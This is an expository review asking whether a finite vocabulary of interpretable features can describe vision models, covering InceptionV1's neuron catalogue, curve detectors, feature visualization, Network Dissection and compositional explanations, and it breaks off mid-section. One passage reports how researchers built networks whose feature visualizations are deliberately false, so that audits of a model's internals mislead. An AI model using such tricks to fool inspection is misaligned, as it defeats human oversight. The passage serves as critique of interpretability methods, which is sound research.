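# Whether a Finite Vocabulary of Interpretable Features Can Describe Learned Vision Models

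## What it would mean to list a vision model's features

A vision model is a computer program that turns an image into long lists of numbers and uses them for a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or matching the photograph to a caption. Engineers choose the program's general structure and the images it learns from, but not what the intermediate numbers stand for. Training determines that by adjusting millions of internal weights until the outputs are right. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers mean. One idea in this field is that they stand for a finite list of features people can understand, such as curves, fur and wheels, which combine into judgements such as "this is a car".

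A car makes a handy test case, because a crude recipe for one is so short: windows above, wheels below.

### From pixels to a label

Take a colour photograph of a car, 224 pixels on each side, and feed it to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, presented under the name GoogLeNet. The photograph arrives as 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. From there the network works in layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers from the set before it. The opening layer slides 64 filters over the photograph. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 × 7 for each colour. At each stop the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and turns any negative total into zero. In symbols, the value of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

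$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c,u,v} w_{k,c,u,v}\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is colour $c$ of the image, $w$ holds the weights, $b_k$ is a constant that training also sets, and $u$ and $v$ run over the cells of the grid. (The formula ignores the fact that these filters move two pixels at a time.)

Each such value is called an activation. Each of the 64 filters produces a 112 × 112 map of activations, called a channel. Because the same weights produce the whole map, researchers treat a channel as one neuron, or unit, whose activation can vary across the photograph.

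Later layers apply the same operation to the maps of earlier layers, so their filters combine patterns instead of pixels. Pooling steps in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results. The module labelled 4c produces a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, or 100,352 activations for one photograph. The channels come from four branches: 256 from 3 × 3 filters, 128 from 1 × 1 filters, 64 from 5 × 5 filters and 64 from pooling. One of the 512 channels is a car detector. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that its activation rises where windows fill the top of the area its filter covers and wheels fill the bottom. After four more modules, the network averages each of 1,024 channels over a 7 × 7 grid. The last layer uses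 weighted sums of these averages to score 1,000 categories, and the network picks the category with the highest score.

The categories come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it contains 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The yearly competition built on it used 1,000 categories and gave each image in the classification task exactly one label. One of those categories is "car wheel", so InceptionV1 got some direct training on wheels. But a photograph of a whole car would normally be labelled only with the kind of car. No label marked where its windows and wheels were, or that the windows belong above the wheels. If the network combines the two in that arrangement, it learned to do so because this helped it classify images.

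InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning it is built from sliding filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other common design, the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and handles them the way a language model handles words. Cutting an image of $H \times W$ pixels into patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so the car photograph with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds a code for its position. It also puts an extra "class token" at the front of the sequence, and this token's final value summarizes the image. In the base-size version, each token holds 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. A neuron here is one of the 768 coordinates, with a separate activation at every token.

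A transformer alternates between processing each token separately and self-attention, which mixes information among all tokens. The patch with the wheel can therefore draw on the patch with the windscreen from the first layer, whereas an early convolutional filter covers only its own neighbourhood. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, convolutional networks have neighbourhood structure built into every layer, while a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations, such as "above", from data.

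Three further models recur in the evidence. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images. Each block adds its result to its own input, $y = F(x) + x$, so it only has to learn a correction. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained without fixed categories on 400 million image–text pairs to match captions to pictures. It processes the images with either a ResNet or a vision transformer. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) presented vision transformers trained on 142 million images without labels or captions, in part by rewarding matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The paper also reduced the patch activations to their three main directions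 of variation and showed these as colours. The same parts of related objects took the same colour across changes of pose and style, so a model can evidently learn something like a division into parts without being given names for them.

### Features, predicates and catalogues

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron, a direction across many neurons, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few learned parts), and a node in a circuit (a group of connected features). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the "vehicle", a piece of the model's internals, from the "content", what that piece represents. A usable definition needs both. A feature is a property of the image that the model's activations represent,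 and researchers read it from a neuron or a direction.

For a layer with activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ at some position, a direction is a list of weights $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and the feature's activation on image $x$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_{k} v_k\,a_k(x).$$

A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah and colleagues also define a feature as a scalar function of the input, and call it meaningful if it responds to a property that can be put into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. For example, a direction that tracks tarmac would predict cars fairly well, but the network might not use it to identify them.

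Features come in degrees. Olah and colleagues report that a curve detector activates strongly for clean curves at the right angle and generally activates moderately for imperfect or tilted ones. A vocabulary entry, however, either applies or doesn't. Turning a feature into an entry requires choosing a threshold $t$. The feature then becomes a predicate, or yes-or-no statement, such as "there is a wheel here", which is true when $f(x)\ge t$.

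That choice can matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car neuron computes $\max(0,\ \text{windows}+\text{wheels}-1)$, where both inputs usually run from 0 to 1. A car with clear windows (1.0) and wheels half hidden in long grass (0.5) scores 0.5. If the wheel threshold is 0.6, "wheel" is false and the rule "windows above wheels" rejects the car. If the threshold is 0.4, the rule treats the car exactly like one whose wheels are fully visible. And if an unusually large area of glass pushes the window feature to 2.0, the neuron reaches 1.0 with no wheels at all, which no rule of the form "windows and wheels" permits. This happens because a sum lets a high value of one feature make up for the absence of another, while a logical conjunction requires both.

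A catalogue is a finite list of features, each with a description, offered as an account of a layer or a whole model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to build one. Researchers can split the network into components and then try to describe each, or they can start with human concepts and search for components that match. If they start with human concepts, people will almost certainly understand the entries, but the catalogue may miss things the network represents that nobody thought to look for.

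### Finite lists come cheap

Finitely many features can describe any vision model, so saying this about a particular model is uninformative. Every network already has a finite catalogue of sorts in its channels. In InceptionV1, the outputs of the two opening convolution stages and the nine modules have 5,744 channels in total. The possible inputs are also finite, since each of the 150,528 values in a stored photograph normally takes one of 256 levels.

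Consider the list "neuron 1, neuron 2" and so on to the end. It leaves nothing out, it comes out the same however often one writes it down, and the weights specify exactly how its entries combine. It is also useless, because nobody knows what neuron 3,107 is. The list of 1,000 output categories fails the other way round. Anyone can read it, and it gives no hint of how the network arrives at "minivan". What gives the question content is a set of four conditions on the catalogue:

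1. People can understand its entries.
2. It is complete: it leaves little of the model's activations or behaviour unaccounted for.
3. It is stable: repeating the extraction gives the same list.
4. Its entries combine into the model's judgements.

People show that they understand an entry such as "wheel" when they can use it to predict, for images they have not seen, where the activation will be high and where it will be low. Agreeing with the label is not enough. Predictions no better than chance count against the entry, and so does a description that fits the ten strongest images but fails on the thousands in the middle range. An entry can be understandable even if it is unfamiliar at first. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. These high-low frequency detectors confused Olah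 and colleagues at first but later seemed simple to them. An entry can also be understandable even if it is odd or reflects badly on the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite findings that image models recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. People can easily understand "fingers" in the entry for a fish. The hard case would be a property that has no description people could use.

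Completeness has two yardsticks, and a catalogue can do well on one and badly on the other. For activations, one rebuilds the layer from the catalogue's entries and measures what is missing. If $h(x)$ is the true list of activations, $\hat h(x)$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average over images, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\frac{\sum_x \lVert h(x)-\hat h(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h(x)-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

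To test behaviour, one passes $\hat h(x)$ to the remaining layers and checks whether the network still outputs "car". A small remainder and an unchanged output are evidence for the feature list, while a drop in accuracy, or a remainder that itself affects the output, is evidence against it. The size of the remainder and the test of behaviour can disagree because variance is a poor guide to importance. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which look almost alike, and the activations that distinguish them might account for a tiny share of the total variance.

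Researchers can test whether a list of features is stable by running the extraction again on the same model, with a different random start or a different sample of images, and comparing the results. Matching entries count in the list's favour. If one run gives "wheel" and the next gives "tyre" and "hubcap", it is fair to ask which of them the network has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that a structure researchers find for a concept may be only one of many representations of it inside the model. It would be hard to call an unstable list the model's vocabulary, though it could still be useful for a particular job.

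A list of features is a vocabulary only if the features combine by rules to produce the model's judgements, and interventions are the best test of this. If the model judges that an image shows a car by combining windows and wheels, then removing the wheel feature's contribution should lower the car score by about as much as the proposed rule predicts. If the score barely moves, or if it depends on thousands of small contributions that no one can state as a rule, the condition fails, even though every feature on the list may be interpretable. The rule must also specify that the windows are above the wheels, because a car lying on its roof has both parts too.

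### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists had a theory of this kind for human vision long before anyone could look for one in a trained network. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise objects from about 36 simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, much as English speakers build all their words from about 44 phonemes. How the volumes are arranged also matters, since an arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup and the same arc across the top makes a pail. By Biederman's count, three volumes and a handful of relations between them can form 154 million objects, while a person can readily tell apart perhaps 30,000. The experiments showed that people could name objects from drawings of two or three parts seen for a tenth of a second. Biederman acknowledged that they did not test the particular set of 36, or even whether the set has a limit.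 The theory also left out things like water and sand, which Biederman supposed people identify mainly by texture and colour.

The modern claim about networks goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020 after spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons. The essay uses InceptionV1 as its main example and makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues modeled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which turned out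 to be badly wrong, and they called their own claims deliberately speculative.

In terms of the four conditions, the claim about features is that people can understand the entries, and the claim about circuits is that the entries combine. The circuits claim is easier to refute, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. Universality goes further than stability because it concerns different networks, not just repeated extraction from one. If its strongest form held, researchers could compile what the essay calls a "periodic table of visual features". By the essay's own account, the evidence in 2020 was anecdotal. Researchers had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four architectures, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

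None of the three claims implies that interpretable features describe the whole model. Olah and colleagues wrote that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable, which could be true even if many others are not. They already knew of one problem, which is that some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. One of them activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

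## Inspecting neurons one by one: the catalogue of InceptionV1

*Zoom In*, an essay by a team at OpenAI, claimed that people can understand the typical neuron. If so, someone should be able to go through a network and write down what each neuron does. The same team tried this on the early layers of InceptionV1 and published the results in the online journal Distill in 2020. Their catalogue sorts the network's first 1,056 neurons into families by what they respond to. It is the fullest hand-made catalogue of a vision model, although it covers only five layers and a little under a fifth of the network's channels. The project grew out of Chris Olah's attempt to spend at least some time on every neuron. Many neurons got only a few minutes, while a few families got months of work and their own articles.

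### How to study one neuron

The most direct way to investigate what a neuron detects is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most strongly. The results can be ambiguous because things occur together in photographs. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) gives the example of neuron 409 in module 4b, whose top photographs show dogs' heads. The photographs alone don't show whether it detects heads, snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads.

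Feature visualization gets around this by synthesizing an image instead of searching for one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, pass it through the network and record the neuron's activation. They then compute the gradient, meaning how much the activation would rise or fall with a small change to each part of the image, and change the image slightly in the direction that raises it. They repeat this 2,560 times. In symbols, they are looking for

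$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{i,j}a_k\big(i,j;\,\tau(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $a_k(i,j;\cdot)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\tau$ is a small random distortion of the image. For neuron 409 the result combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the layout of a head, which favours the first reading.

Without a constraint such as this distortion, the search ends in noise full of fine patterns that raise the activation but never occur in photographs. At every step, the procedure therefore shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. Only patterns that still raise the activation after these changes continue to grow. A stronger constraint is to have a second network steer the search towards realistic images. The results can then look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come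 from the neuron and which from the second network.

One synthesized image can also give too narrow an idea of what a neuron responds to. For neuron 143 in module 4a, the basic search produced eyes and downward curves, much like the top of a dog's head. The team then synthesized several images together, with a penalty whenever two of them activated the same combinations of channels. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs supported this interpretation, as one that strongly activated the neuron showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

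The remaining evidence comes from the weights. For each neuron, the catalogue displays the 50 neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next layer with the strongest connections to it. The weights become easier to interpret once those neighbours have names. For example, almost all the large weights of one neuron in module 3a are negative, and they connect it to colour detectors. The neuron therefore activates when none of those colours is present, roughly NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …), which makes it a detector of black-and-white regions. The team used each neuron's feature visualization as its name, the way a programmer gives a variable a memorable name, and said that the picture was not meant to capture everything the neuron does.

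### From edges to fur in five layers

The first layer, conv2d0, has 64 neurons. Most are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour gives way to another. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the catalogue, puts 85% of the layer in these two families, leaving about ten other neurons. The team had found the same two families at the start of every vision model they examined. InceptionV1's versions are messier than most, which they guessed was because the training signal had not reached the early layers very well.

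Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with light and dark swapped. Some of the 64 neurons in the second layer, conv2d1, add up both members of a pair, along with filters at similar angles. These "complex Gabor" neurons respond to an edge whichever side of it is dark, and they still respond if the edge shifts slightly. Neuroscientists had long known of cells in the visual system that behave this way.

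Shape detectors first appear in the third layer, conv2d2, which has 192 neurons. About 25% of these neurons are line detectors, which respond to a single longer line. Others detect tiny curves and corners, one detects a tiny circle, and a growing number detect textures and colours.

Module 3a has 256 neurons, which detect a much wider range of features. They include black-and-white detectors, detectors for small circles and eyes, and the high-low frequency detectors that puzzled the team at first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article, found that these last neurons often activate at the edges of objects but also where fine detail meets a smooth area with no object boundary, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong name. The module's triangle detectors do respond to triangles, but later layers mostly seem to use them as general detectors of several edges at once, so a name that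 fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly can still describe its function poorly.

Module 3b has 480 neurons. Its boundary detectors combine several cues, such as the high-low frequency detectors from 3a, and respond to a change in colour or detail largely regardless of its direction. Other neurons combine curves into circles, spirals and S-shapes. There are also crude head detectors and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction, probably because ImageNet contains many dog breeds. But many neurons in this module do not fit neatly into a family. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things, and the team found them difficult to describe.

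The team suspected that some of the families were "real" but described many others as "categories of convenience" or as categories in which they had low confidence. They asked whether their grouping reflects real clusters among the features or is just helpful to people and somewhat arbitrary, and they left open whether a "periodic table" of low-level visual features exists. The list may therefore not be stable, because another group looking at the same 1,056 neurons might well draw the lines between families elsewhere and end up with a different vocabulary.

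### Curve detectors, the best-tested family

Ten neurons in module 3b respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them as a test case because curves are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges. Nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, while many researchers doubted reports of detectors for ears or faces. The paper argues that curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than something that merely accompanies curves; that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no meaningful second function; and that together they cover every angle.

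Feature visualization supports the first claim, since it produced curves every time, even with the penalty for similar images. The article's analysis of photographs concentrates on neuron 379, which activates in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so the team checked whether it was detecting clocks. Before the step that zeroes negative totals, the neuron's value is a weighted sum, so each neuron in the previous module contributes exactly its weight times its activation. The team synthesized images from these contributions and got the curves in the photographs.

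Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. The labels separated well by activation, and the images with the strongest activations were reliably curves. The sample had a fixed number of images from each range of activation, so the team also weighted the labels by how often each range occurs across ImageNet. By that count, most images labelled as curves activate the neuron only weakly or not at all. A few labelling errors can easily produce this pattern when real curves are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one image patch in 10,000 holds a clear curve and activates the neuron strongly, and that the labeller wrongly writes "curve" on one in 1,000 of the others. The false curves then outnumber the real ones ten to one.

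The team therefore asked what share of the neuron's total output comes from curves:

$$\frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{curves}}a(x)}{\sum_{x}a(x)}.$$

Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55%. The article attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and says that visualizing the contributions from the previous module reveals faint curves in many supposedly curveless images. This is plausible but slightly circular, because the previous module has its own curve detectors, so a visualization of its contributions will tend to contain curves whether or not a person would find any in the photograph. The 55% is solid evidence that neuron 379 mainly detects curves, but weaker evidence that it detects nothing else.

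The tuning curves, which plot a neuron's activation as one property of the image changes, are more convincing. The team borrowed this method from neuroscience. They took images that strongly activated one of the ten neurons, rotated them step by step and recorded all ten. Each neuron's activation peaked at a different angle and fell smoothly on either side, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. This leaves open whether such a family is better described as ten features or as one continuous range.

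The team also drew curves from scratch, varying angle and radius. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Sharp angles activated the neurons mainly when one arm lined up with the preferred curve, and the activation grew as the corner became rounder, as it should for a curve detector. But changes in a curve that people can barely perceive sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. So "curve at this angle" predicts the broad pattern of a neuron's activations much better than it predicts any single activation.

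The description also gets less clear-cut one module later, in 4a. One neuron there looks like a curve detector with confusing extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it activates for the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" fits better. The article uses this neuron to show that interpretation can be subjective, because a person has to decide whether to describe it in terms of abstract curves, coffee cups or something in between.

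### Writing the neurons by hand

A person can look at many pictures and still be wrong about how a neuron works. Building the neuron from the explanation is a harder test, and the weights suggested a simple explanation. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 × 5 grids of weights that link early curve detectors to the later ones in 3b. When an early and a later detector have the same preferred angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up short pieces of curve at the positions where its preferred curve would have them. Early detectors for the opposite orientation get negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred angle.

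*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) turned this account into a working network. Gabor filters feed into detectors for lines and small curves, which feed into detectors for full curves, with positive weights along each shape's path. According to Olah, a short Python program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program could be short mainly because an explanation of one neuron covers all its rotated copies. The hand-written neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones do, across a range of angles and radii, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

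This is the strongest evidence in the catalogue, because neurons built from a wrong explanation would probably have behaved differently. The explanation is good enough to reproduce the learned neurons' main behaviour, but the poorer handling of colour and texture suggests that it leaves something out. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the learned neurons have many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

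### Whether the pictures can mislead

Very few neurons got this treatment. Descriptions of most neurons rely heavily on a feature visualization and some photographs, so their accuracy depends on how reliable the visualizations are. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argued in *Don't trust your eyes* that the visualizations are not trustworthy, and gave three kinds of evidence.

First they built networks in which the visualizations are simply false. Take a neuron $F$ that responds to feathers and a neuron $D$ that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images, which is an easy distinction to learn. With a very large constant $k$, define a new neuron

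$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max\big(0,\;F-k(1-E)\big).$$

On photographs the first term vanishes and $A$ behaves as a feather detector. During feature visualization the second term vanishes, so the resulting image is a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make feature visualization of its neurons produce other neurons' visualizations, or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without any loss of accuracy.

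Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that Olah's team studied, so on its own this result is a warning about audits of other people's models. The next experiment used an ordinary InceptionV1. If a synthesized "cat" image shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs from the same category. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesized images scored about 0, which means they resembled photographs of their own category no more than photographs from other categories did. The score rose only in the last third.

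At best, a feature visualization gives the images that activate a neuron most and least, and the activation values for those images. Guessing the midpoint of these two values as the activation $f(x)$ of every other image keeps the error to at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule based on this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any neuron there is another with the same two extreme images for which the rule's error is at least that large. A better guarantee requires strong extra knowledge about the function, such as knowing that it is a straight line in a single variable.

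Defenders of the method had already conceded part of this. *Feature Visualization* stated in 2017 that the technique would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. *Curve Detectors* warns that a neuron might behave quite differently at moderate activations than at extreme ones, and it therefore sampled photographs from the whole range. The theorem does not apply to that kind of evidence, since it concerns predictions from the extremes alone. The layer-by-layer comparison tested only visualizations of the last layer's category neurons, and a curve detector a few layers above the pixels may well fare better.

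These replies support the claims about the curve detectors, but they give much less support to the labels that someone assigned to other neurons in a few minutes. *Curve Detectors* maintains that a visualization and a set of photographs together are strong evidence of what a neuron does, and that its authors understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. Geirhos and colleagues also advise combining the two, but they recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They note that people can manipulate a model's top photographs too. Their advice seems right for most of the catalogue. The quick labels are reasonable guesses, and confirming one would take the kind of extensive work done on the curve detectors.

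Researchers have since tried to improve the pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that older methods gave few interpretable images for networks newer and larger than VGG, and presents a method, MACO, that also marks where a neuron's feature lies in an image. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) guide the synthesis with statistics from real images, which reduces artifacts and repetitive patterns. The theorem still applies to both methods as long as they search for the strongest activation. Borrowing more from real photographs also makes it uncertain again which parts of an image come from the neuron.

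### What a search by hand can miss

Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". The 10,000 is a round number and must include more than output channels, because the network has only 5,808 of those, counting conv2d1. Coverage in early vision was about 80%. If "early vision" here means the 1,056 neurons in the catalogue, the team understood about 850 of them and only about a quarter of the rest. The rest include the neurons closest to the network's output, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

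The curve family also took months to study, though the team had expected it to take a week. They argued that the basics of most families are much quicker to grasp. This is probably true, but such quick interpretations are the most vulnerable to the objections of Geirhos and colleagues.

In the same talk, Olah raised another problem, which more time would not have solved. A feature might exist only as a small part of many neurons' activity, so someone who inspects neurons one at a time could describe every neuron correctly and never find it. Inspection can establish what a particular neuron does, as it did for curves, but it cannot show that the list of features is complete.

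The ten neurons in the curve family leave two large gaps in the angles they cover. *Curve Detectors* explained these gaps partly by pointing to other neurons that respond to curves at two angles at once. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders, which identify directions across many neurons, to InceptionV1. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) recounts that these researchers found curve detectors that the search by hand had missed.

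## Matching neurons to labelled concepts and logical formulas

Cataloguing neurons by hand can take months, and the result depends on who does it. A faster approach starts with a fixed vocabulary of concepts. Researchers collect images in which people have outlined each concept, and a program checks which neurons respond in the outlined areas. The program can go through every neuron in a network and give each match a score that anyone can recompute, but it can only match neurons to concepts in the vocabulary.

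### Scoring neurons against a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Network Dissection*. Their concepts are the 1,197 classes in Broden, a set of labelled images that they merged from five existing collections. The classes cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to exact pixels, but a texture or scene label applies to a whole image. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", but not "left", because Broden omits position words. A single Broden label therefore can't express that a car's windows are above its wheels.

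The method has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that neuron $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, so that $P(a_k>T_k)=0.005$.
3. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled area $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$.
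5. Give the neuron the label with the highest score, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose the collection has 10,000 pixels (all numbers here are invented). The neuron's mask covers 50 of them, 60 are labelled "wheel", and 22 are in both groups. Together the two areas cover 50 + 60 − 22 = 88 pixels, so the IoU is 22/88 = 0.25, which would be an excellent score. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out the bus and airplane detectors of two networks for scoring above 0.25.

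The cut-off of 0.04 is much more lenient. If 54 pixels have the label "wheel" and the neuron's 50-pixel mask covers only 4 of them, the union is 100 pixels and the IoU is 0.04. A neuron can therefore count as a wheel detector when about nine tenths of its strongest responses are outside the wheel. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random areas of these sizes would share about a quarter of a pixel on average. A low score can also result from the method itself. If the sky fills 1,000 pixels, no neuron can score above 50/1,000 = 0.05 for "sky", even if its whole mask lies in the sky.

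A neuron can also detect a concept fairly well without outlining it well. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe an airplane neuron with an IoU of only 0.09. A threshold on its activation still separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the others with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The number of concepts a layer matches depends heavily on the network and its training. Among the last convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues compared, ResNet's matched the most distinct concepts, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and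 one trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network had learned to detect these objects without any object labels. These counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because this study used the top 1% of activations, 1,825 concepts, and a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects) instead of human outlines.

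Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768, and it matched many more distinct concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not add a significant number. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. The levelling-off is weak evidence that the vocabulary is finite, because the count leaves out any feature that Broden has no label for.

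The team also asked people to check the labels. For 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters agreed with a description written by another person. Shown the 15 images that most activated each of these neurons, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of Network Dissection's labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. Early neurons respond to simple patterns, and Broden has few labels for these. For example, the method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

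### Rotating the neurons

A neuron is one of infinitely many directions in a layer's activation space. If most directions matched some concept, neurons would not be special for matching one. Earlier research had suggested that they are not special, finding no difference between single neurons and random combinations of them.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation $Q$, which replaces each neuron with a weighted mixture of all 256. No information is lost, because the next layer can undo the rotation:

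$$g(f(x)) = g\big(Q^{\top}Q f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the network up to that layer and $g$ is the rest. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the angle grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the number dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the network could do its task about equally well from activations that matched far fewer concepts.

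This is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with single neurons. But the experiment only shows that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, and random directions are a weak baseline because each one mixes hundreds of neurons. It doesn't test carefully chosen directions, which might match more concepts than neurons do.

### Combining labels into formulas

A single label often describes a neuron poorly, even one that people can understand. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for formulas that combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using 1,105 concepts from Broden. For one neuron, they found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

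The following invented numbers show how such a formula can beat a single label. The neuron's mask again covers 50 pixels.

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Shared with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 30 | 10 | 70 | 0.14 |
| water | 100 | 32 | 118 | 0.27 |
| water OR river | 130 | 42 | 138 | 0.30 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 60 | 40 | 70 | 0.57 |

Adding "river" adds ten pixels where the neuron is active and 20 where it is inactive. Excluding blue pixels then removes 70 pixels from the formula's area, only two of which were in the mask.

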